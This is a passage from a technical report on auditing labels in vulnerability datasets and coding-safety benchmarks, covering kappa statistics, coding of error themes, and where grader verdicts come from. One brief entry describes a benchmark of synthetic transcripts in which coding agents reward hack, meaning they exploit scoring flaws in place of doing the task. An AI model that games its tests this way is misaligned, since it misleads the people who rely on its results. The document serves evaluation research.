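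| | Risse and colleagues: right | Risse and colleagues: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues: right | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Croft and colleagues: wrong | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 26 | 44 | 70 |

The teams agreed on 24 + 30 = 54 functions, or 77.1%. If each team had accepted as many labels as it did but picked them at random, both would have accepted a given label with probability 38/70 × 26/70, or 20.2%, and both would have rejected it with probability 32/70 × 44/70, or 28.7%. Chance agreement is the sum, 48.9%, so kappa is (0.771 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) = 0.55.

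Kappa depends heavily on how unevenly the verdicts are split. In another part of their survey, Nong and colleagues had three authors recheck 33 disputed entries. Almost every verdict upheld the original entry, and the authors agreed 96% of the time on average, yet the kappas for the three pairs were only 0.47, 0.65 and 0.65. When nearly all verdicts are the same, chance agreement is close to 90%, so one or two disagreements can remove much of the agreement beyond chance that kappa measures. An auditor of a very clean benchmark should expect the same effect and publish the full table of counts alongside kappa.

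The effect also casts doubt on one published kappa, so the percentage agreement reported with it is better evidence. Risse and colleagues report 98% agreement and a kappa of 0.96 for their second round, on whether each flaw needed outside context. Those two numbers imply a chance agreement of 50%. But the final verdict was "needs context" for all 151 functions, so chance alone would account for almost all of the 98% agreement, and kappa would be near 0. The published kappa makes sense if they calculated it over all 300 functions, including those they had rejected in the first round.

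### Agreement within and between the teams

Before discussion, Croft and colleagues' two reviewers had a kappa of 0.627. Risse and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 82% of functions, with a kappa of 0.64. The kappa of 0.55 between the teams is a little lower, as one would expect from their different rules. But this is not firm evidence that the teams agreed less with each other than their own reviewers did, because the between-team kappa is based on only 70 functions and has a rough 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.75. The figures are also not directly comparable, since the within-team kappas cover several datasets and compare individual verdicts before discussion, while the between-team kappa compares each team's settled verdicts.

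The 14-to-two split of the 16 disagreements is more informative than kappa. If each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time. Kappa would be only slightly lower if the disagreements had split eight and eight, so it barely reflects this imbalance.

Agreement within a team can be high for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Suppose that ten of 70 sampled functions are callers of vulnerable code, and that two reviewers without a rule for callers disagree on five of them. Adopting the rule that callers count as vulnerable would remove all five disagreements, but so would the opposite rule. Either rule would raise agreement by seven percentage points, but they would give the ten functions opposite labels, and at most one set of labels can be right under the benchmark's definition. Two reviewers who accept every label without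 checking it would also agree perfectly.

Reviewers from one research group may also share unwritten assumptions about which bugs matter to security, and will then make the same mistakes. A high kappa shows that reviewers applied their rules consistently. To check whether the rules fit the benchmark, an auditor has to compare them with the benchmark's stated definition, bring in an outside reviewer, or use other evidence, such as the results of running the code.

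### Settling disagreements

Both teams resolved their disagreements through discussion. An 82% agreement rate on 300 functions leaves about 54 on which the reviewers began with different verdicts or only one had a verdict, so the discussions influenced the result. Auditors should keep the original verdicts and notes. They need the verdicts to calculate kappa, and a consensus verdict does not show whether a reviewer was persuaded or just gave way.

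Reviewers can settle some disagreements better with written rules than by a vote. In Nong and colleagues' recheck, three reviewers all rejected one entry, but two proposed one replacement category and the third proposed another. The team decided by consulting the definitions in its codebook. Before the main work, the coders had also independently classified the same set of papers, found two points on which their readings differed, and added rules with worked examples. A label audit can do the same with ten or twenty practice items that do not count towards the result.

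Some disputes should stay unresolved because there is too little evidence to settle them. Two experts reviewed 581 verdicts reached by the language-model agents in *VulValidate* and marked each as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. They marked 12 as contradicted and 24 as lacking sufficient evidence. The corrected datasets omit both groups.

### Whether function-level labels are ill-defined

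Risse and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their second round of review. They argue that if a function is vulnerable only because of the program around it, asking whether an isolated function is vulnerable is an ill-defined problem. Even `find_user` would be harmless in a program that only passed it names from a fixed list. So an auditor might seem to be checking labels that have no right answer.

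The argument is convincing as a criticism of the test, but less convincing as a criticism of the labels. Risse and colleagues' reviewers reached a verdict on 297 of 300 functions once they could see the surrounding program, and their individual verdicts agreed far more often than chance would explain. A label such as "vulnerable" can be true or false of a function in a particular version of a particular program. But a model that is shown only the function lacks the information to work out the answer, even if every label in the benchmark is correct.

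Stricter labelling rules do not remove this problem. PrimeVul's rules favour flaws with a simple fix in one function, but *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes flaws of this kind that a reader could not recognise without knowing what other functions do or what other code runs at the same time.

Models can nevertheless score well on such tests. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurred in a function. On Big-Vul it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector. The scores were 0.62 and 0.68 on Devign, and 0.11 and 0.48 on DiverseVul, the only dataset where the classifier fell far behind. A high score on Big-Vul or Devign is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize the flaws, although Risse and colleagues did not prove that the leading detectors rely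 on similar shortcuts. Correcting the labels would not necessarily remove the shortcuts.

An auditor's simplest response is to tie each label to a program and commit, and to object if the benchmark claims more than that. Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul all identify the commits, so a benchmark builder can recover the surrounding code and give it to the model. Gao and colleagues did this for 1,128 pairs of functions from before and after a fix, and report F1 gains of 3% to 15% across types of flaw. But the context has to be well chosen. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* found that adding it naively did not effectively solve the problem, and Risse and colleagues warn that a model may ignore the added code and keep using shortcuts.

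Another response is to score the versions of a function from before and after a fix as a pair, as Ding and colleagues did with PrimeVul. The two versions share most of their words, so word counts are much less useful for telling them apart. But the model may still lack the context it needs, and the auditor has two labels to check, since the fix may have failed. Models have done poorly on paired tests. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports that every model tested on one paired benchmark, CWE-Trace, scored between 49% and 54%. It also cites work by Zibaeirad and Vieira that traced such scores to models giving the same answer for both versions.

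Benchmark builders could also let a model decline to answer when the function alone is not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues mention this option and its drawback, which is that declining would be the right response to practically every item correctly labelled "vulnerable" if their 151 functions are typical.

A more promising approach is to score a tool's explanation of a flaw instead of a yes-or-no answer. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, still call yes-or-no evaluation of isolated functions invalid (Böhme co-authored the Risse study). Their tool, Creed, reports the cause of each suspected flaw and the conditions under which an attacker could exploit it. They count a report as correct if it matches the CVE description, commit message and patch. Creed correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities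 and produced 7.9 reports for each one it found. That ratio treats unmatched reports as false alarms, although many seemed reasonable, so the true ratio may be lower.

Liu and Böhme accept that some flaws are independent of context. One of their examples is a function that lets a user cancel someone else's payment because it checks only that the payment belongs to the right site and has the right status. A caller could check who owns the payment first, though, so it is doubtful that this flaw is independent of context.

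*VulContextBench* instead scores the context that a coding agent retrieves. In both designs, reviewers would have to check more than a one-word label. For Creed's evaluation, they would have to confirm that the reference evidence gives the right cause and conditions, and for *VulContextBench*, that the code listed as necessary context is necessary.

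## Sorting the reviewers' reasons into kinds of error

Risse and colleagues rejected 61 of the 100 "vulnerable" labels they checked in Big-Vul and 50 of the 100 in Devign. The error rates are fairly close, but the causes differ. More than half of the Devign errors came from commits that fixed no vulnerability, whereas almost half of the Big-Vul errors came from follow-on edits. Devign therefore needed a better way to find security fixes, while Big-Vul needed a better way to pick out the faulty function within a fix. An auditor can find such differences by sorting the reviewers' reasons into kinds of error and counting each kind.

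### Thematic analysis

The usual method for sorting such notes is thematic analysis, which *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) defines as "identifying, analyzing, and reporting patterns within the data". The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke set out a widely used version in 2006, and Croft and colleagues cite it for their own analysis. Adapted to a label audit, the method has six steps:

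1. Read all the notes on rejected labels before sorting any of them.
2. Give each note a code, which is a phrase of a few words for why the label is wrong.
3. Group codes that describe the same kind of mistake into themes.
4. Write a codebook that gives each theme a definition, an example and a counter-example (a case that looks similar but belongs elsewhere).
5. Have a second person sort the notes again using only the codebook, and measure how often the two agree.
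6. Revise the definitions that caused disagreements, and sort the affected notes again.

The invented notes below show steps 2 and 3. "Wrong commit" means that the commit repairs no vulnerability.

| Function | Reason note | Code | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count_users` | Drops an unused variable. Fixed query, no text from the visitor. | removes dead code | unrelated edit |
| `ZSTD_encodeSequences` | Adds a debug message and nothing else. | adds logging | unrelated edit |
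| A caller of a function with a buffer overflow | Passes the buffer's size because the called function now requires it. | passes new argument | follow-on edit |
| A function changed to save memory | Commit makes the program use less memory. Nothing unsafe before or after. | performance change | wrong commit |

Research teams divide this work in different ways. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how developers review code changes written by AI, two coders independently examined 100 survey responses and merged their categories into one codebook with decision rules. They then applied it separately to the remaining responses, and a third person settled any disagreements they could not resolve by discussion. In *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023), one author coded every survey answer and a second coded only 10% of them, which takes less work.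 A label audit seldom has enough errors to need this shortcut. Croft and colleagues had only 96 to sort across their three real-world datasets.

Braun and Clarke advise against agreement statistics in reflexive thematic analysis, and *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) follows that advice when analyzing interviews. That method suits research that interprets what people said, but an auditor wants counts that another auditor could reproduce, so agreement between coders matters. *Plausible Is Not Enough* uses the name "codebook-based thematic coding" to distinguish the two approaches.

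### Writing the codebook

A codebook for labels taken from fixing commits might start with these three entries:

| Theme | Definition | Example | Counter-example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong commit | The commit repairs no vulnerability | A D2A commit that mentions "memory" but fixes no unsafe operation | A genuine fix that also reformats this function (unrelated edit) |
| Follow-on edit | The developer made this edit because of the fix, but the function is not the source of the flaw | A caller that passes a newly required buffer size | A caller in which the developer only renamed a variable (unrelated edit) |
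| Unrelated edit | The commit repairs a vulnerability, but this edit has another purpose | The FFmpeg line where a named equivalent replaced a constant | The Chromium edit to how `read_only` expresses the false case (follow-on edit) |

Definitions alone leave some cases open. The developer who fixed Zstandard may have added the debug messages while investigating the overflow, which would connect them somewhat to the fix. One way to settle such cases is to ask whether the edit would have made sense as a separate commit if nobody had repaired the flaw. Debug messages count as unrelated under this rule because they would have made sense on their own. Passing an argument that the called function does not yet accept counts as a follow-on edit, since it would not have made sense without the repair.

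### Three audits, three sets of names

Croft et al., Risse et al., and Chen et al. each published the kinds of error they found, but under different names. The comparison below matches the kinds by definition.

| Kind of error | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong commit | inaccurate vulnerability fix identification | patch commit identification | no separate category |
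| Follow-on edit | cleanup changes | structural changes | relevant consistency |
| Unrelated edit | irrelevant code changes | unrelated changes | irrelevant |
| Function is only part of the flaw | counted as correct | no separate category | vulnerability spread across multiple functions |

Risse and colleagues match the categories differently. They equate their "structural changes" with Croft's "irrelevant code changes" and their "unrelated changes" with Croft's "cleanup changes", but the definitions show that these pairs should be swapped. Risse and colleagues give adding a buffer size to a function call as an example of a structural change, and Croft and colleagues list altered parameters under cleanup. Risse and colleagues' examples of unrelated changes are removed whitespace and added comments, and Croft and colleagues put style changes under irrelevant changes. Croft and colleagues also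 state that cleanup changes relate to the fix and are therefore not irrelevant.

A reader could easily make this mistake from the names alone, because "cleanup" ordinarily suggests tidying up whitespace. Seeing the two sets of definitions and examples side by side would make the mistake much less likely.

Chen and colleagues' "irrelevant" category is broader than the others. They had no category for wrong commits, so those labels presumably went under "irrelevant".

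### The counts

Croft and colleagues reported each theme's share of the errors as a percentage. Multiplying these percentages by the number of errors gives whole numbers. For example, 25% of the 32 Big-Vul errors is eight. The table shows the results of applying the corrected crosswalk to all three audits.

| Dataset | Audit | Labels checked | Wrong commit | Follow-on edit | Unrelated edit | Only part of the flaw |
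|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Croft and colleagues | 70 | 15 | 9 | 8 | – |
| Big-Vul | Risse and colleagues | 100 | 13 | 29 | 19 | – |
| Big-Vul | Chen and colleagues | 32 | under unrelated | 3 | 16 | 5 |
| Devign | Croft and colleagues | 70 | 5 | 3 | 6 | – |
| Devign | Risse and colleagues | 100 | 27 | 19 | 4 | – |
| D2A | Croft and colleagues | 70 | 50 | 0 | 0 | – |
| DiverseVul | Risse and colleagues | 100 | 1 | 23 | 11 | – |
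| DiverseVul | Chen and colleagues | 50 | under unrelated | 6 | 9 | 5 |

The reversed crosswalk makes the two Devign audits seem to agree, because it matches the 43% of Croft's errors classed as "irrelevant" with the 38% of Risse's classed as "structural". With the corrected crosswalk, unrelated edits make up 43% of the errors in Croft's audit and 8% in Risse's. These shares also depend on how many errors of other kinds the reviewers found, so it is safer to compare unrelated edits as a share of all labels checked. On that basis, they come to 9% and 4%, a much smaller gap.

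The Big-Vul counts help explain why Risse and colleagues rejected more labels than Croft and colleagues. Wrong commits and unrelated edits together account for 33% of the labels in the Croft audit and 32% in the Risse audit, while follow-on edits account for 13% and 29%, respectively. This 16-percentage-point difference is about as large as the gap between the two error rates, as we would expect if Croft and colleagues accepted callers that Risse and colleagues rejected.

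Despite similar totals, the two teams disagreed about some individual functions. On the 70 functions that both teams checked, Croft and colleagues blamed a wrong commit for 15 labels and Risse and colleagues for at most 13, so they must have treated at least two functions differently. *VulValidate* also rejected 11 labels that Croft and colleagues had accepted, and for ten of these it gives causes such as mass refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), whitespace-only changes and test code. Croft and colleagues therefore seem to have accepted some labels because they missed unrelated edits, rather than because they applied a lenient rule about callers.

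In DiverseVul, Risse and colleagues attributed 23% of labels to follow-on edits, while Chen and colleagues attributed 12%. The second figure rises to 22% if it includes the functions that Chen and colleagues considered only part of a flaw. The two teams may have been describing similar functions in different terms, but the samples are too small to be sure.

### From kinds of error to repairs

Each kind of error comes from a particular step in building the dataset. Wrong commits come from mistakes in finding fixes, while follow-on and unrelated edits are included because the builder labels every changed function. Risse's counts show roughly how much each repair could achieve. The table assumes a filter that removes every false label of one kind and no correct ones.

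| Dataset | Labels right now | After removing wrong commits | After removing follow-on edits | After removing unrelated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 39% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| Devign | 47% | 64% | 58% | 49% |
| DiverseVul | 65% | 66% | 84% | 73% |

Better commit identification would help Devign the most and DiverseVul hardly at all. One way to improve it is to check each commit against an independent source, such as a CVE record. Risse and colleagues credit this cross-checking for the lower share of wrong commits in Big-Vul and DiverseVul.

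Scripts can remove some unrelated edits. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, excluded test files, documentation and configuration files when they assembled a dataset from three earlier ones. Removing follow-on edits is harder, and for Big-Vul and DiverseVul it is both the most valuable repair and the most difficult. Lu and colleagues report that their source datasets used several methods to separate relevant changes from the rest, including language models that score relevance, with people checking a sample.

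A theme can be too broad to suggest a repair. All 50 D2A errors fall under the theme of inaccurate fix identification, but Croft and colleagues describe two causes. D2A's search misclassified ordinary commits as security fixes, and most of the static analyser's warnings were false alarms. A better search would not make the warnings more reliable. Over 97% of the warnings are in the analyser's lowest reliability class, so dropping that class would leave little of the dataset. A codebook for D2A should therefore have a separate theme for each cause.

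A label rejected for "wrong commit" may still be true, because that reason only describes how the label arose. *VulValidate* confirmed ten such labels in Big-Vul, apparently out of the 13 that Risse and colleagues rejected for this reason, so removing them all could discard true labels. An auditor can avoid this by recording the source of the mistake separately from the verdict on the code.

Grouping errors by theme is more useful than listing individual corrections when errors rarely repeat. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* describes 434 records for which reviewers confirmed that the NVD gives the wrong type of flaw. These records contain 384 different pairs of wrong and right types, and 94.8% of them occur only once, so a table of past corrections would rarely help with a new record. But the reviewers could sort almost all the errors into six themes. The largest, at 23.1%, is naming a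 consequence of the flaw instead of its cause.

For CVE-2026-26014, for example, the NVD lists exposure of sensitive information, but the actual flaw is that the program can reuse a nonce, a number that must be used only once with each encryption key. Errors like this suggest that whoever assigns the type should look at the patch as well as the description. In another 7.8% of the errors, the record lists both a wrong type and a correct one because different organizations added types and nobody reconciled them. Adding a reconciliation step would fix these errors.

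The shares in that study are only approximate. They add up to 101.2%, which is more than rounding can explain, and several do not correspond to a whole number of records (23.1% of 434 is 100.3). Converting the shares back to counts is a quick way to catch such problems.

### Weaknesses in the published counts

The smallest error counts are too small to justify choosing one repair over another. Croft and colleagues found 14 errors in Devign, of which six were unrelated edits, five wrong commits and three follow-on edits. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unrelated edits runs from about 21% to 67%. A kind of error that made up a tenth of the total would have a 23% chance of not appearing among the 14.

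The sample-size formula for label accuracy also works for themes, but it gives the number of errors needed instead of the number of labels. Estimating a theme's share of the errors to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 97 errors. Finding that many takes more checking in a cleaner benchmark. Reviewers would have to check about 210 labels at the error rate Croft found for Big-Vul, and about 485 at the lower rate for Devign.

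Croft's and Risse's counts add up to the number of rejected labels, so each rejected label was assigned only one kind of error. But if a commit fixes no vulnerability and only reformats a function, reviewers could reasonably choose either "wrong commit" or "unrelated edit". If they consider the commit first, they will record a wrong commit, and the count of unrelated edits will understate how many labels a formatting filter could remove. *Plausible Is Not Enough* allows several codes per response, and a label audit could do the same. The percentages may then add up to more than 100, so the auditor should report how many labels have more than one code.

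The review instructions can also determine some themes in advance. Risse and colleagues told their reviewers to mark a function "secure" if it was not the source of the flaw or if the commit addressed no vulnerability, so two broad reasons for rejecting a label were in place before anyone wrote a note. Risse and colleagues also knew Croft's themes, since they were reproducing part of Croft's audit. The similarity between the two sets of themes is therefore weaker confirmation than if the teams had worked independently.

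None of the three audits has a theme for damaged copies of code, either. In a separate automatic check, Croft and colleagues found 273 Big-Vul entries that were missing the end of the function. A reviewer who reads the function in the original program may not notice that the dataset has only part of it. Comparing the stored text with the original would help, as would an "other" category for notes that fit no theme. The NVD study left 3.9% of its errors outside the six themes.

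None of these audits reports how well reviewers agreed on the kinds of error. The kappas from Croft's and Risse's teams measure only agreement on whether labels were right, and the NVD study's kappa of 0.87 measures agreement on whether a record was wrong. Reviewers who agree that a label is wrong can still disagree about why. Croft's and Risse's teams rejected the same 30 of the 70 Big-Vul labels they both checked, so comparing their reasons for those 30 would directly test the crosswalk.

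### Open coding with a pilot

Lu and colleagues used a stronger design, although they sorted mistakes in language models' explanations of vulnerabilities rather than errors in dataset labels. They used open coding, in which coders develop the categories from the material. They collected 4,560 explanations from ten models and had another model, GPT-5, judge whether each identified the known root cause. They then drew 400 for human review, half from those GPT-5 accepted and half from those it rejected.

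The coders first worked through 40 explanations together to write guidelines. They then coded the other 360 independently, reached a kappa of 0.85 and discussed their disagreements, with a senior author deciding the hardest cases. The kappa rightly excludes the first 40 explanations, because the coders had already agreed on those.

The resulting codebook defines 12 kinds of failure in four groups. For example, "spurious causality" means treating a superficial feature of the code as the cause of the flaw, while "incomplete evidence" means ignoring a check that would refute the conclusion. One explanation can have several codes, which allowed Lu and colleagues to find that failures often occurred together, as when a model misread the order in which code runs and then based an unsupported claim on that mistake.

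Their design has some of the same weaknesses as the label audits. They do not make clear whether the kappa of 0.85 covers the choice among the 12 kinds or only the judgement of whether an explanation was right. The human reviewers overturned 9% of GPT-5's rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances, which leaves about 185 flawed explanations, or an average of roughly 15 per kind if each explanation had one code. Lu and colleagues do report an average kappa of 0.72 between the codes GPT-5 assigned using the codebook and the human codes, but that figure does not measure how well two people would agree.

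A label auditor could borrow their sampling method. If a quick first check can pick out suspicious labels, reviewing more of those will uncover more errors to sort for the same effort. The auditor would then have to weight the results, because the error rate in this sample is higher than in the whole benchmark.

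## Finding where a coding-safety benchmark gets its labels

Coding-safety benchmarks use the same words for different findings. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, pass a model's code if none of their 189 static-analysis rules matches it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, call code secure if it passes tests based on a past security fix. *SoK* (2026), an overview of research on secure code generation, describes an analyser's label as "a property of the checker" and a passed exploit test as a property of the code. Before drawing a sample, an auditor needs to find out what each label means and where it came from.

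### A form for label sources

The form's four main entries are the claim, the proxy, who or what applied the label, and the surviving evidence. Each label needs its own form. CyberSecEval, the benchmark from Bhatt and colleagues, needs at least two forms because it also contains 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and a language model judges the answers to those requests.

In SusVibes, for example, Zhao and colleagues build each task from a commit that fixed a security flaw. They go back to the version just before the fix, delete the feature that contained the flaw, and ask a coding agent to write that feature. In one task, the feature is `verify_password`, a function in the web framework Django. One agent's version returned immediately for accounts without a usable password, so an attacker could use the faster response to work out which usernames exist.

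| Entry | Label on the task | Verdict on a model's code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, version and item | SusVibes, 186 tasks; `verify_password` | The same task; code by SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Claim | Developers once wrote this feature with a known vulnerability | The code works and avoids that vulnerability |
| Proxy | A fixing commit with a CVE identifier | Passing the existing functional tests and the security tests from the fixing commit |
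| Applied by | Two datasets of fixes, ReposVul and MoreFixes, supplied the commits; a coding agent chose the code to delete and wrote the request | Developers wrote the tests, engineers revised some of them, and a test run gives the verdict |
| Evidence kept | The CVE record and the program before and after the fix | The tests and a software environment for running them |
| Still to check | Does the commit repair the flaw in the CVE record? | Did anyone save the model's code and the test output? Would the tests accept a different secure solution? |

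The claim can be hard to identify because papers sometimes state it inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues call test results "a practical proxy for security" in their limitations, but in their abstract they state without qualification that only 11.8% of one agent's solutions are secure. Bhatt and colleagues say their rules look for insecure coding practices rather than specific vulnerabilities, but in their summary they report how often models suggested "vulnerable code". The auditor should copy the narrower definition into the form.

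A benchmark's version matters because its grader can change while its name stays the same. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) released 101 Python prompts. It took security verdicts from the static analysers Bandit and Semgrep and used a language model only to judge whether the code worked. A month later, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) described RiskyPy as having 73 tasks and used a language model to judge security as well. The security grader was changed because the analysers had also helped to select the tasks.

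### Benchmarks sorted by proxy

A benchmark's tasks and verdicts often come from different sources. Benchmarks in the first group below take their tasks from known vulnerabilities and their fixes, and grade answers mainly with tests or exploits. The other groups are sorted by what supplies the verdict or label.

Fixing commits:

- SusVibes asks an agent to rewrite a feature that developers later had to fix.
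- SecureVibeBench, formerly SecureAgentBench, is from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*. They trace each fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw and set that commit's job as the task. A working exploit makes the answer "vulnerable", and a new Semgrep warning makes it "suspicious".
- CASE-Bench, from Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, removes the region of code that a fix changed, then runs expert-written tests and an exploit on the replacement.
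- LSCBench, from Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, turns each of 150 known flaws into three tasks of increasing size, with tests that security experts wrote or rewrote.

Static analysers:

- CyberSecEval uses one set of rules both to find risky code for its tasks and to grade the answers.
- LLMSecEval is a set of prompts without a fixed grader. In the survey by Firouzi and Ghafari, three of the four papers that used it ran CodeQL and Bandit, and the fourth relied on manual inspection.
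- SecurityEval is a similar set. Both papers in the survey that used it ran the same two analysers and added some manual review.

Tests and exploits written for the benchmark:

- *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks that ask for the server side of a web application. An answer is insecure if any of the benchmark's attacks on the running program succeeds.
- CWEval, from Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEval*, has 119 tasks. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), its security tests run each program on input designed to trigger one weakness.
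- SecCodePLT, from *SeCodePLT* (2024), uses partly automated task creation and proof-of-concept tests.

LLM judges:

- RiskyPy belongs here as Lunghi and colleagues scored it, and under static analysers as first released.
- SafeGenBench combines an analyser with a judge, and SecCodeBench-V2 uses a judge when its tests cannot decide, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

Prompt categories:

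- *RMCBench* (2024) has 473 prompts that ask a model to write, translate or complete malicious code. The prompt's label is "malicious", and a second label records whether the model refused.

Transcript annotations:

- TRACE, from Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, has 517 synthetic transcripts of coding agents at work. Three engineers labelled transcripts for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

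### Equivalent errors

The table matches four errors from vulnerability datasets with errors that could arise in the same way under each proxy. It does not show how common these errors are. A narrow test rejects correct solutions because it requires one particular implementation, and a wide test checks behaviour that the task does not specify.

| Error in a vulnerability dataset | Fixing commits | Static analysers | Tests and exploits | LLM judges | Prompt categories | Transcript annotations |
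|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fix: the commit repairs no vulnerability | The task comes from an ordinary bug fix | A rule matches safe code | The "attack" does no harm | The judge reports a flaw that does not exist | A harmless request counts as malicious | Honest work counts as a reward hack |
| Follow-on edit: the fix required a change elsewhere | Narrow test, tied to the developers' fix | **No equivalent** | Narrow test, tied to the builders' own solution | **No equivalent** | **No equivalent** | **No equivalent** |
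| Unrelated edit: the change had another purpose | Wide test, covering another change in the commit | The warning concerns a weakness outside the label's claim | Wide test | The judge fails code for a fault unrelated to security | **No equivalent** | Careless work counts as a reward hack |
| Missed flaw: nobody had reported it | The tests look only for the old flaw | No rule covers the flaw | No attack reaches the flaw | The judge overlooks the flaw | A malicious request counts as harmless (**no equivalent** if every prompt has the label "malicious") | A reward hack goes unnoticed |

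Big-Vul's rule labels each function separately, whereas a grader usually gives one verdict on a whole answer. If an analyser puts its warning on `show_profile` instead of `find_user`, the location is wrong, but the verdict is right because the program is still vulnerable.

Labels based on tests can have a similar problem. Suppose the developer who fixed `find_user` also made it raise an error called `InvalidName` for suspicious input, and wrote a test that expects this error. If a model wrote safe code that used a placeholder in the query but didn't raise `InvalidName`, the code would fail the test and be labeled "vulnerable". An LLM judge could make the same mistake if its instructions included the developer's fix as the reference answer.

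In generation benchmarks, the errors in the first three rows generally make models look less safe than they are, while missed flaws make them look safer. These opposing errors can partly cancel out in an average score, so a plausible score is no evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

Code that does nothing is another source of error. The table has no row for it because vulnerability datasets take their code from working programs. An empty `find_user` function, for example, has no SQL injection vulnerability. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) shows a real case where a technique for making a model's code safer left only an import and a function declaration, which would pass every security test. Yu and colleagues guarded against this by running an implementation that refuses every request on all 145 of their tasks. They had to strengthen the functional tests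 for six tasks before that implementation failed every task. An auditor should add "does not work" to the codebook for any benchmark that scores security separately from function.

### What hand review requires

Reviewing labels by hand, as is done for vulnerability datasets, can also work for coding-safety benchmarks if the label can be checked, the evidence is still available, and the reviewer can see the context.

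Two studies suggest that the wording of the claim affects how often reviewers agree. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness in each piece of code and reached a kappa of 0.94. Lunghi and colleagues' two experts had to decide whether code contained any vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task. They agreed on 33 of 50 samples, for a kappa of 0.36. One called 30 samples secure and the other 17, so they seem to have applied different thresholds. The comparison is rough because the code and the reviewers differed, and Firouzi and Ghafari may have calculated kappa after discussion. Even so, written rules for borderline cases seem to matter more when the claim is broad.

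A reviewer may be unable to tell from code alone whether it is malicious. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a script to encrypt a home directory could protect the owner's files or be part of ransomware, which locks people's files for money. They therefore tested openly malicious requests. A reviewer can judge such a label only by reading the request.

A fixing commit normally stays in the program's history, but a model's answer exists only if someone saved it. Running the model again may not reproduce the answer. Lunghi and colleagues found that models accessed over the internet gave varying output even at the setting meant to remove randomness. An auditor therefore needs the original answer, the grader's output and the exact version of the tests or rules. Lunghi and colleagues kept a fixed copy of Semgrep's rules and released the generated code with their human labels. An auditor may also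 be unable to trace where a task came from. LSCBench has 35 scenarios that experts based on vulnerabilities in their companies' own code, so an outside reviewer has no public CVE record to consult.

Reviewers need more context for some tasks than for others. Two experts working with Yu and colleagues recorded whether the necessary security precaution could be inferred from the task's description and the file being edited. It could in only 38 of the 145 tasks. In 99 others it depended on code elsewhere in the program, and in the remaining eight even that code was not enough. A reviewer who saw only the description and the file would lack essential information for about three quarters of the benchmark. TRACE's transcripts simulate the use of tools, so if a transcript leaves out a detail, there may be no real program in which to look it up.

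### Auditing verdicts as well as tasks

A faulty task can make the verdict wrong for every model, while a grader's mistake may affect only code written in a certain style. For example, a rule that looks for database queries joined with a plus sign would catch the old `find_user` but miss code that inserts the name with a formatting function. An auditor would not find this mistake by checking the tasks, or by checking the verdicts on one model that always uses plus signs.

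An audit of a generation benchmark should therefore sample both the tasks and the grader's verdicts on code from several models. *TestJack* (2026), which describes a system for auditing coding benchmarks, similarly distinguishes analysing a task in advance from examining what agents submit. It notes that people have to repeat a manual audit of submissions for every new agent and run.

An audit that covers several models needs a larger sample. If an auditor samples 100 verdicts, split equally among four models, the margin of error for each model is about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence. Each answer should come from a different task, because answers to the same task tend to share faults, as labels from the same commit do. The sample should include both "secure" and "vulnerable" verdicts, and the auditor should hide the verdict and the model's name from the reviewers.

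### Existing audits

No published study appears to have taken a random sample from a coding-safety benchmark, had two reviewers independently check it and write down their reasons, and sorted those reasons by type of label error. Firouzi and Ghafari came closest. One reviewer checked 1,080 answers to LLMSecEval and SecurityEval tasks, and a second checked 108 of them. But all the answers came from GPT-4o, and the study does not sort the analysers' mistakes by cause. It describes patterns only in GPT-4o's critiques of its own code.

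Other teams have done different parts of the procedure. Zhao and colleagues had five engineers grade the security tests for 200 candidate tasks, but only on whether the tests were too closely tied to the developers' fix. Yu and colleagues compared their grader's results with manual attempts to exploit the code and found 95.7% agreement, but they did not classify the disagreements.

Audits of ordinary programming benchmarks have classified errors in more detail. *CodeAssay* (2026) reviewed 138 tasks against a written rubric and found at least one defect in 87. Weak tests affected 59 tasks, and 28 tasks had tests that required behaviour the description did not mention. These two defects correspond to a missed flaw and an unrelated edit, but the tasks measure whether code works, not whether it is secure.

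## Benchmarks built from fixing commits

Benchmark builders use a fixing commit as the source of both the code a model must write and the tests that grade it. If the commit also includes an unrelated edit, the model may have to rewrite code that has no bearing on security, or its secure answer may fail a test for something nobody requested.

### From commit to task

The usual procedure has five steps:

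1. Separate the commit's changes to the program from its changes to the tests.
2. Go back to the version just before the fix.
3. Delete the code around the changed lines.
4. Write a request for the missing feature that says nothing about security.
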